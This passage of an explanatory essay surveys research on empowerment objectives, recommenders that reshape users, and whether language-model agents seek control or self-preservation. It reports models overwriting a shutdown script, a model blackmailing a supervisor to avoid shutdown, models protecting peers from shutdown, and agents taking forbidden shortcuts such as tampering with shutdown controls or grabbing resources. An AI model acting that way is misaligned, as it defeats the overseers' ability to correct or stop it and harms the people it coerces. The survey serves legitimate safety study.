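Du and colleagues also had 20 people play *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot shared the controls but couldn't see the landing site. It earned a reward for successful landings and, in one version, a bonus for empowerment. The bonus measured how much the lander's final position varied over ten random sequences of actions, which is quicker to compute than exact empowerment. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. The copilot with the bonus mostly slowed and steadied the craft, although players' comments suggest that this somewhat reduced their control over left and right movement.

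When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered in the air. A large enough bonus makes hovering worth more than landing. Suppose landing earns 100 points and ends the game, the pilot has 3 bits of influence on every step in the air, and the copilot gets a bonus of c points per bit. With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying the landing by one step loses 1 point and gains 3c points. If c is greater than ⅓, the copilot should wait. It faces the same choice on the next step, so it should never land.

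A better estimate of empowerment wouldn't necessarily solve this problem, because landing in one place really does rule out landing anywhere else. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) give a more ordinary example in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. A family that has a child has fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that stops families from having children.

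### From kitchens to computer code

Myers and colleagues developed a method that works in more complicated environments. It rewards the assistant for the person's effective empowerment, which is the influence of the actions the person actually takes. The assistant learns to predict the future both with and without knowing the person's latest action. It gets more reward when knowing the action makes the prediction much better, because the action then made a real difference to what happened.

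They tested this in *Overcooked*, a cooking game, with a simulated person. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 5 when it used Du and colleagues' method. In another kitchen, one pot was nearly full, but the assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added its own to that pot, which gave the person's choice more effect.

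Myers and colleagues also prove a link between influence and success:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward.

Here β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions, and e is about 2.72. A person with a lot of effective empowerment can't have a very low average reward. But the proof assumes a long horizon and a world where the person can reach every state. It also averages over goals spread evenly across all states, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular person's goal.

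Another drawback of rewarding effective empowerment is that fully predictable actions earn nothing, so an assistant could raise its score by making a person less predictable when they have already made up their mind.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) use the same fact in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. When a programmer writes routine code, each word is easy to predict and carries little information about the finished program. The researchers therefore trained language models to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. Another language model, standing in for a person, wrote the programs used for training. From a random point in each program, the method takes the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next three words have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. Their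 combined probability is 0.94, so the assistant learns to suggest them. If the fourth word has a probability of 0.4, the combined probability falls to 0.38, and the assistant learns to leave that word to the programmer.

In simulations, this raised the success rate on hard coding problems by an average of 192% over ordinary fine-tuning. In a study of 18 people, 14 preferred it to an untrained model that could suggest up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. It made far fewer suggestions, and they accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% of the untrained model's.

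This is good evidence that people like assistants that leave decisions to them, but much weaker evidence about whether human empowerment is a safe goal for a capable agent. The assistant learned to copy predictable text, and its training never rewarded it for planning to increase anyone's influence. Ellis and colleagues themselves warn that training an assistant to empower itself "would create a general power-seeking agent". Myers and colleagues note that changing the sign of their reward would produce an agent that minimises a person's influence, and that someone might use such an agent against political opponents.

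There is still good reason to look for ways to reward an AI for people's influence, because training an assistant to get good ratings may reduce people's control over their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

### Is human empowerment almost enough?

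Jacob Cannell's online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues that an AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values to be safe. He starts from instrumental convergence, the claim that over a long enough period, the best plans for almost any goal begin by gaining power. An AI that gains power for people is therefore doing what they would need whatever their values turn out to be. In his view, an advanced AI will also need models of other people and a way to estimate its own empowerment, so designers could make it altruistic by applying that estimate to people instead of to the AI itself. Cannell adds that human values will probably change, so giving an AI a fixed list of them could be disastrous.

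The first step has the same weaknesses as the convergence thesis. Tarsney proved that no measure of power can reliably rank choices that open some possibilities and close others, and most important choices in a person's life do both. Applying the estimate to people may also be hard. One commenter had a concept of empowerment but didn't know how they would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle, and suspected that an AI's concept would be just as unreliable in unfamiliar situations.

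Cannell concedes that an altruistic AI would at first seek power for itself. People would find it very hard to tell such an AI from a selfish one by watching it, so he suggests testing AIs in simulated worlds and examining their internal workings. He also thinks that an AI with the right objective doesn't need to accept correction. That is hard to reconcile with his concession, because we most need to be able to correct an AI when it is gaining power and we can't tell whether it is altruistic or selfish.

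Other commenters doubted that people would like the results, because an AI that wants someone to have resources would want that person never to spend them. It might also benefit from changing people's desires until they cared only about power. Cannell replied that the AI could usually create wealth more easily by itself, and that it would have to preserve people's identities for their empowerment to mean anything. A commenter answered that preserving identity would be only a constraint, so the AI would have no reason to protect any part of a person's character that the constraint left out.

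The most serious disagreement is about choices that a person means to be final. One commenter cited the hovering copilot, along with tourists who board a submarine and protesters who tie themselves to trees. Cannell answered that *Lunar Lander* is too short a game to be a fair test. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years of life ahead, landing safely would keep more options open than hovering. This is a good reply about landing, but it doesn't address people who want to give up options permanently. When asked about a person who decides to die after centuries of life, Cannell said that any fully aligned AI would prevent suicide. Another commenter pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia.

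Experiments that Cannell cites in his favour also show the problem. Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues trained an assistant to keep options open for another agent, the leader, in a gridworld. The assistant learned to open a door for the leader. When it planned far enough ahead, it also let the leader into a narrow tunnel with a large reward at the end. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel to preserve the leader's options, because the leader would have had fewer inside.

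Cannell's solution is to use learned human values for the near future and empowerment for the distant future. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also limits the role of empowerment, with the system putting more weight on preserving people's options as it becomes less confident about their preferences. Such a system would let a pilot land once it was clear that the pilot intended to. This seems much better than maximising empowerment all the time, but it works only if the system can tell when it is uncertain.

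### Influence that people can't use

A person can also score high on a measure of influence without having any useful control. One of Cannell's commenters imagined an AI that forces someone to sit in front of a box that encrypts their every action and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The information measure would be very high because the person's actions would determine everything, but the person couldn't steer towards any particular outcome.

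In a related result, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that relabelling the outcomes leaves the mutual information unchanged but can reduce the person's success rate to zero. Suppose a lift has four buttons for four floors, and an assistant secretly rewires it so that every button leads to the wrong floor. The four buttons still lead to four different floors, so the passenger still has 2 bits of influence. But until the passenger learns the new wiring, the lift never goes where they want.

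Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore measure power by the goals that a person could attain:

power = log₂ Σ C(g)².

C(g) is the discounted probability that the person would attain goal g if they had it, and the sum covers all possible goals. The measure accounts for human mistakes. Suppose a person chooses from a menu and is ten times as likely to pick the option they want as any one of the others. The table ignores discounting and gives both measures in bits.

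| Options | Chance of getting the one they want | Empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 2 | 1.24 |
| 9 | 56% | 3.17 | 1.47 |
| 30 | 26% | 4.91 | 0.98 |

An empowerment maximiser would keep adding options, but a robot that maximised the new measure would stop at nine. For a similar reason, the robot would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order. If the person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99, the robot does best to ask once.

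This robot might still resist shutdown, even though it is rewarded for a person's influence. In a simple model with two buttons, one that pauses the robot and one that destroys it, Heitzig and Potham prove that the robot will usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently deprive the person of its help. The robot may disable the pause button too if the person depends on it heavily or is very likely to press either button.

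Heitzig and Potham also expect that such a robot might gain more power than it gives people, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might also mislead people about each other if the false beliefs made them more successful. Heitzig and Potham haven't tested these predictions on trained agents.

### When helping one person disempowers another

Most of these proposals consider only the person the assistant serves. Yang and colleagues, in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied what happens to a bystander. They built five-by-five gridworlds with a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and boxes. The user and bystander each head for a goal, and when either reaches it, a new goal appears elsewhere. Neither can walk through a box.

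Their measure compares the trained assistant with a reference assistant that acts at random. For each assistant, they add up the bystander's effective empowerment over the episode, with later steps counting for less:

disempowerment = bystander's total with the reference assistant − bystander's total with the trained assistant.

If the bystander's total is 20 bits with the random assistant and 15 with the trained one, the disempowerment is 5 bits. Unlike relative reachability, this measure can detect a loss of influence if the bystander still ends up in the same places but other agents now decide when.

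Yang and colleagues then prove a theorem about when an assistant will disempower a bystander. It concerns trade-offs, which are actions that raise the user's present and future empowerment but lower the bystander's. If the trained assistant makes trade-offs more often than the reference assistant does, and the extra ones lower the bystander's empowerment by more than everything else could raise it, the bystander ends up with less empowerment overall. For example, if there are ten extra trade-offs and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least half a bit, the bystander has a net loss unless they gain 5 bits or more elsewhere. The proof only adds up gains and losses, but it shows that an assistant can disempower someone without having any goal that concerns them.

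The researchers generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability. In each, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach the goal. They call the second method goal inference, although their appendix indicates that this assistant could see the user's goal. The table shows how often each assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
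|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be chance, but those in the last two are not. More capable assistants weren't always more harmful. An empowerment assistant that could move any box disempowered fewer bystanders than one that had to stand next to a box to move it, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

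The bystander was severely disempowered in some layouts. In one, an empowerment assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because freeing the bystander would not have increased the user's influence. The bystander had less influence there than with the random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident.

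### Freezing the bystander

In the last condition, the assistant could stop the bystander from moving for three steps at a time. In the layout the researchers examined, it did so whenever the bystander tried to move while the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inference assistant freezes the bystander because it treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant estimates the user's influence by simulating a bystander who moves at random. They think this estimate already accounts for the bystander's movements, so the assistant gains less by stopping them.

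If this explanation is right, the low 27% figure depends partly on how the researchers estimated empowerment. Unpredictable neighbours reduce an agent's empowerment, so an estimate that fully accounted for a frozen bystander staying still might reward freezing. The results also depend on the reference assistant, which acts at random and so presumably freezes people sometimes when it can. That lowers the standard the trained assistants have to meet, but it does so equally for both objectives, so it can't explain the gap between 27% and 96%.

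In the pump-room example, the robot had a reason to lock people out because its reward favoured stability. The goal-inference assistant had an ordinary goal, helping someone reach a cell in a grid, and no reward for stability, predictability or influence. It still gained power over another simulated person by suppressing that person's movements. In this experiment, the ordinary goal led to disempowerment much more often than the reward for influence did. Designers therefore can't prevent this behaviour just by avoiding intrinsic objectives. An agent may suppress other people's unpredictability whenever it interferes with the agent's goal, the agent can stop it, and the reward gives those people no weight.

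### Counting everyone's influence

To protect the bystander, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment, which they call joint empowerment. They tested it in 110 further layouts, where agents had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals on average, but the user reached significantly fewer.

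An equal sum can still sacrifice the weaker party. Suppose an assistant can give the user 3 bits and the bystander 1, or give the user 5 and the bystander none. The second option has the higher sum, 5 against 4. Heitzig and Potham instead combine people's power as

−log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power),

where ξ sets how strongly the formula protects people with little power. With ξ at 1, the first option scores 0.68 and the second −0.04, so the assistant leaves the bystander with some influence. With ξ at 3, no gain for seven people who start with 1 bit each can make up for taking someone else's last bit.

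Designers would have to decide how much help the user should give up for the sake of bystanders, a choice that can't be settled by experiment. The assistant would also need to know what each bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues think may be unrealistic when there are many of them.

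## Do systems rewarded for predicting people make people more predictable?

The agent in the office simulation could steady the workers' energy use because it set their prices. A system that only makes predictions can also affect people's behaviour, because people and companies often act on its predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give an example in *Performative Prediction* (2020): a bank expects an applicant to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. A system making such predictions can lower its error by learning more about people or by changing them, much as a surprise minimiser can either model a ball's motion or stop the ball.

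### A forecast that makes itself true

Suppose a news site forecasts how often a group of readers will click on political stories, and displays those stories more prominently when the forecast is higher. When the site forecasts 50%, the readers click 70% of the time. Each percentage point that it adds to the forecast makes them 0.2 points more likely to click. This is a version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, in which

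actual rate = ½ + μ + εθ.

The forecast is ½ + θ, μ is the readers' own leaning, and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. Here μ and ε are both 0.2.

A model trained on clicks from before the launch forecasts 70%, but readers then click 74% of the time. If the site keeps retraining the model on the new clicks, the forecast rises to 74%, then 74.8%, and settles at 75%, which is exactly right only because the site made that forecast.

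| How the site chooses θ | Forecast | Actual rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains once: μ | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Retrains until nothing changes: μ/(1 − ε) | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Plans for its own influence: μ/(1 − 2ε) | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The planned forecast is almost 7 points too high but still has the lowest error, because readers who click 77% of the time are easier to predict than readers who click 75% of the time. We therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether a system has described people or changed them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes and still make forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from the truth.

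### Why one-step training doesn't reward steering

The main reply to the worry is that ordinary training does not reward what the last row of the table describes. In supervised learning, a system adjusts its predictions to fit outcomes that have already happened. Adjusting them cannot change those outcomes, so a forecast gets no credit for making the people who later read it easier to predict.

Retraining weakens this reply less than one might expect. The new data reflect the system's influence, but each round still treats them as fixed, which is why the site stopped at 75% instead of going on to 83%. Retraining can even make people less predictable. Suppose the readers have no leaning of their own and the influence is 0.8. A forecast of 60% produces clicks 58% of the time, a forecast of 58% produces 56.4%, and repeated retraining ends at 50%, where the squared error is 0.25, the highest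 for any forecast in this example. A system that took its influence into account would forecast 100%, get clicks 90% of the time and have an error of only 0.10. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes the same problem, in which retraining settles on the model with the greatest error on the data it produces.

Retraining on data from influenced behaviour can still change people in unintended ways. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a real platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from the new behaviour, and users remained more engaged with the platform after the campaign ended.

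### How selection can reward it anyway

The reply fails if someone chooses between whole systems by their results. Suppose two versions of a recommender start with readers who click 70% of the time. Even a perfect forecast of that rate has an expected squared error of 0.21. One version happens to raise its readers' click rate to 90%, which lowers the error to 0.09. A company that later keeps the version with the lower error will keep the one that changed its readers, although neither version planned to change anyone.

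In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether prediction systems learn to change their own data. They call an incentive *hidden* if a system would do better by changing its data but training doesn't lead it to do so. In their simplest test, a system predicts two random numbers that are both zero on average, so the intended answer is zero for both. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero on the next step. If each number has a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting zero for the first and just over 0.5 for the second reduces this to about 1.25.

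Systems with ordinary training gave the intended answer. Krueger and colleagues then kept the same measure of error but added *population-based training*, which trains many copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the systems often learned to predict more than 0.5.

Making an agent short-sighted doesn't reliably hide the incentive either. In a second test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting added ½ point to its immediate reward but took 1 point off its reward on the next step. An agent with a discount factor of zero counts only immediate reward, so it should always defect. Yet in three of five runs, an agent trained with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, cooperated 80–90% of the time, without any selection between agents. The agent tended to repeat its actions, so when it cooperated,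 it was usually also receiving the benefit of having cooperated on the previous step. Q-learning wrongly credited that benefit to the current action.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating systems between copies of the environment, so that each system's changes would benefit the others. This mostly worked in both tests, but it failed in a simulation of a news recommender. The simulated users became more interested in whatever the recommender put at the top, and were more likely to return if they liked it. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and made users' interests change faster and further. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused extra change only when recommenders were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that stronger predictors can better exploit their influence.

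Real platforms also compare versions over long periods. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes a 60-day Netflix experiment with 8.6 million subscribers. A platform that chose between versions by engagement at the end of such a test could favour one that had changed its users' tastes, though this is not a finding about Netflix.

### Russell's claim about recommenders

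In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the bolder claim that the best way for an algorithm to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He says that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithms push users towards extremes, with consequences that include the resurgence of fascism.

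The forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* agrees that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change preferences, but doubts that current ones do. Changing people is hard, and a recommender may gain far more by showing them what they already like. A recommendation can also change what someone watches without changing what they want, for example by showing them a channel they would always have enjoyed.

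A recommender's incentive to make people more predictable depends on how far into the future it is trained to maximize clicks. Suppose a left-wing reader clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. Showing a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average. If the post annoys the reader enough to raise their click rate on later left-wing posts by 2 percentage points, the recommender recovers the loss after 15 more left-wing posts. A recommender trained to maximize only the next click would never show the right-wing post for this reason, but one trained by long-horizon reinforcement learning might.

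Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a Q-learning recommender to make 30 recommendations to each of a set of simulated readers who reacted in this way. With left-wing readers, it first tested what they liked, then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which made them more partisan, and spent the second half showing them left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing readers, but didn't use the strategy on centrists because it couldn't polarise them. A crude rule that chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with the most successful one earned similar rewards, but the algorithm still arrived at the polarising strategy whenever the researchers retrained it.

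In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose choices were more predictable when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them towards those tastes. The table gives total engagement, then the value of the same recommendations judged by users' original tastes and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

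| Recommender | Actual engagement | By original tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks far ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks far ahead, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender moved users' tastes into one narrow region and scored highest on engagement, but its recommendations were worthless by the users' original tastes. The short-sighted recommender moved tastes in the same direction, but not as far. Penalizing the far-sighted recommender during training for recommendations that scored badly in the last two columns largely prevented the shift, but somewhat reduced engagement.

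The penalty has the same problem as penalties for side effects. An agent that compares everything with the starting state has a reason to keep people from changing their minds, so Carroll and colleagues didn't rely on people's original tastes alone. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what an AI should do when it can influence what people want, and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

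All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers built in both a way to change them and a reward for doing so. The results are good evidence that learning algorithms will find such a strategy when it exists and is rewarded, but they are no evidence about how easily a recommender can change real people.

### What happened to real users

The best evidence that a feed algorithm changes opinions comes from an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative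 direction on a combined index. Switching had no significant effect on party identification or on hostility between parties.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was switched off. This may explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes.

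These results support only part of Russell's claim, that a recommender can change people and that the change can last. The users' opinions moved in one political direction, which doesn't mean they became more extreme or easier to predict. The experiment also doesn't show whether X's algorithm promoted conservative posts because of their later effect on users or just because they attracted clicks.

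In other experiments, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed nearly 9,000 people balanced or slanted recommendations on a site that imitated YouTube, and detected no polarising effect on their attitudes. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments couldn't detect a strategy that takes months to change attitudes.

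Recommenders also don't always narrow what people choose. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that replacing Netflix's recommendations with random ones would reduce engagement by 16% and barely increase the diversity of what people watch. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) finds that studies of the question often conflict. Experiments on real platforms tend to be short, while simulations can run longer but depend on assumptions about users.

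### Predictable writing

The most direct evidence that predictions make people more predictable comes from a study of phone keyboards. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) asked 109 people to write 12 photo captions each, sometimes with three suggested words above the keys and sometimes without. They counted a word as predictable if the keyboard's model would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter, even if suggestions were hidden. With suggestions always visible, 61% of words were predictable, compared with 55% when suggestions were hidden, and each caption had about one fewer unpredictable word. For example, someone might write "man" instead of "hitter".

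The model had learned from existing captions and received no reward for changing what people wrote or for having its suggestions accepted. The writers became more predictable because the predictable words were easier to enter. This is influence over people, but it isn't power-seeking, and removing any incentive to steer people wouldn't prevent it.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which language models made people's writing more alike and influenced the opinions people expressed. Some of this effect may come from text the model wrote rather than from a change in the writer. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) searches unscripted podcasts for words typical of chatbots, because speakers there can't paste in a model's text.

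If people adopt a model's style and developers then train the model on what those people write, the model's style and theirs could reinforce each other. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) describes this process mathematically and shows how repeated use of a model can make writing more uniform. It considers whether developers give everyone the same model or a personal one, and whether they keep training the model on text it has influenced.

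## Do today's language-model agents show drives for control or self-preservation?

Some language models are rewarded for predictability, but in their own words rather than their environment. They are the closest match among today's language models to the surprise minimisers described earlier. Most of the evidence about control and self-preservation, however, comes from models that developers trained on ordinary goals, such as solving problems and following instructions. If one of these models disables an off-switch, it may have a drive for control or survival, meaning a tendency to seek these things even when they don't help with its task. But it may also be trying to finish the task or get a high score, or imitating what people and fictional machines do in its training text.

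### Rewarding a model for being sure of itself

Before a language model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *No Free Lunch* (2025) describes a family of training methods that compute a reward from these probabilities, so that nobody has to supply correct answers. Some of them reward low entropy. Intuitor, the method introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), uses a related measure called *self-certainty* as its only reward. For a single token, this is

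KL(U ‖ p) = Σ (1/V) × log₂ [(1/V) / p(token)],

where *p* is the model's probabilities, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and U gives every token the same probability. The model's reward for an answer is the average over its tokens. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, the two measures compare as follows, in bits.

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
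| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2 | 0 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 1.36 | 0.62 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.24 | 2.99 |

Entropy can't fall below zero, but self-certainty has no upper limit, because it keeps rising as the probabilities of the unlikely tokens approach zero.

During training, the model writes several answers to each question, and the algorithm makes those with above-average self-certainty more likely. It doesn't check whether the answers are right. This training can still help because models tend to be less confident when they lack the knowledge a task needs. A model can also become more confident in its final answer by working through the problem in more detail.

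*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether training on average self-certainty keeps improving a model's reasoning. It cites evidence that this training can cause *entropy collapse*, in which the model's outputs lose their variety. Once all the answers to a question are nearly the same, the algorithm has little to compare. The paper proposes using the certainty signal more selectively.

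Entropy collapse resembles dark-room behaviour, since the easiest way to be sure of the next word is to write something predictable. A model that only answers questions can do little else to make the next word more certain. It also can't gain by getting easier questions, because the training algorithm compares answers to the same question with one another.

An agent that acts over many steps could influence what it has to respond to later. For example, a customer-service agent rewarded for self-certainty might average 3 bits per token in routine conversations and 2 in complaints. If a fifth of its conversations are complaints, and all conversations are equally long, its overall average is 2.8. It could raise this to 3 by hiding the complaints form, which would give it a small amount of power over people. But it might raise its average just as much by sending every complainer the same stock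 reply. There seems to be no published test of what a trained agent would do here, so the work on certainty rewards is not yet evidence for or against control-seeking.

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, went further and let a small model choose its own reward. The model rated each of its answers from 0 to 9, and the algorithm used the rating as the reward. Zhong describes this as a toy project. The 60 training runs all started from the same model but produced different personas. One trained model simply described its own answer as a complete draft worth full marks. Many claimed to have feelings or to be conscious, which the original model always denied, although some answered yes to any question. The models had nothing to control except their own words. The variety of personas is a good reason not to take a model's statements about its own wishes at face value.

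### A maths quiz with an off-switch

Palisade Research ran the shutdown experiment mentioned at the start, in which models working through mathematics problems sometimes overwrote a shutdown command. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, a notice told the model that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

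The researchers then told the models to accept the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, its resistance was still 67%. It fell to 2% when they told the model that this instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

A team at Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour, since the models had been asked both to solve the problems and to let themselves be switched off. The team specified which request took priority and told the models that they could comply by asking for the next problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro then complied in all of 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini in all of 500 each. The models still complied every time when the team told them that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and every time when the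 shutdown request came after they had finished the problems.

These results fit task pursuit much better than a drive to survive. A model with such a drive should have resisted more strongly when it faced being wiped, and should have resisted shutdown even after finishing its work. Palisade's researchers think the behaviour comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. A weak preference for survival could still exist, because a model that resisted once in 1,000 runs would have a good chance of passing this test.

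*The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that most models became more likely to resist shutdown when Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction to allow it into the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions. Models normally give the system prompt priority over what a user types, so the move should have reduced resistance if the models had only been unsure which request mattered more. A survival drive doesn't explain the increase either, because a model is switched off just as completely whichever message contains the instruction. The result mainly suggests that developers can't count on models to rank instructions as intended.

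Some AI safety researchers think the task-pursuit explanation supports the original worry. Instrumental convergence requires only a goal that is harder for an agent to achieve once it is switched off, not a wish to survive, and solving the maths problems is such a goal. An agent could work this out afresh for each new task and resist shutdown on most of them, without any lasting goal of its own. Others reply that if resistance comes from the goal in the prompt, people can change the prompt, and that a sentence about priorities was enough here. The two sides disagree about whether such sentences will still work for agents on long and valuable projects, where nobody can list in advance every action that should be off limits.

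Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that the task involved no significant harm and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one of the thirteen models. The models could also edit the program that was supposed to stop them. A model's output has no effect until some program carries it out, so an operator with an off-switch outside that program could still have ended the quiz.

### Blackmail, survival and solidarity

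An experiment in the system card for Claude 4, Anthropic's published report on the model, is harder to explain as a model pursuing its task. Claude could read a fictional company's emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Blackmail goes beyond resisting correction because it is an attempt to control what a person does.

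In a later version, Anthropic's researchers gave the models no goal and described the replacement as having exactly the same aims. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. They had no unfinished task to protect, so this is better evidence of a tendency towards self-preservation than the maths quiz. But secret affairs and deadlines are also common in thrillers, and a model trained on many stories may choose blackmail because that is how such a plot usually continues. The researchers suspected a mixture of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about what the company would want, and distrust of the set-up.

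Imitation might also explain why models protect each other. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study of *peer preservation*, in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down. They did this more often when they had information that other models were present in the scenario. The models may be reproducing a pattern from human writing, in which people protect their families and sometimes strangers. The researchers also suggested a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". A drive for its own survival wouldn't lead a model to protect another, at least when doing so brings it no benefit. If the same models protect themselves and others, a single habit learned from human text could account for both.

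To try to separate self-interest from imitation, an experimenter can check whether a model judges its own case differently from someone else's. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this general approach, looking for self-preservation through logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. For example, an experimenter could describe two AI systems and ask a model whether the better one should replace the other. If the model approves the replacement as an outsider but rejects it on the same facts when it would be the one replaced, its decision depends on whose survival is at stake. This still wouldn't show why, because the model could be imitating people in stories, who are also biased towards themselves.

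### Seven office jobs with a shortcut

Threats of replacement make it hard to tell how a model would behave in ordinary work. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) therefore gave ten models seven routine computer jobs, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one job, a team's cloud budget was too small, and the agent could ask for more or quietly take credits from another team. In another, the agent had to finish some analyses before its machine was switched off, and could tamper with the shutdown controls. The shortcuts gave agents resources, more time or continued access. The researchers ran each job under eight conditions, three times for each model, and determined what the agent had done by checking the state of the computer afterwards.

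Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The table gives the number for each condition.

| Condition | Shortcuts taken in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Same, but with monitoring | 6 |
| Same, but with vague rules | 14 |
| Same, but with critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
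| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Agents were most likely to take the shortcut when the official route was blocked, but more than half of the shortcuts came in runs where that route was open. Stronger language about the stakes made no difference. In 83 cases, the records clearly showed the agent using the shortcut for its task. The agent had tried the official route first in 74 of these and had opened the relevant rules before acting in 69, so ignorance of the rules explains few of them.

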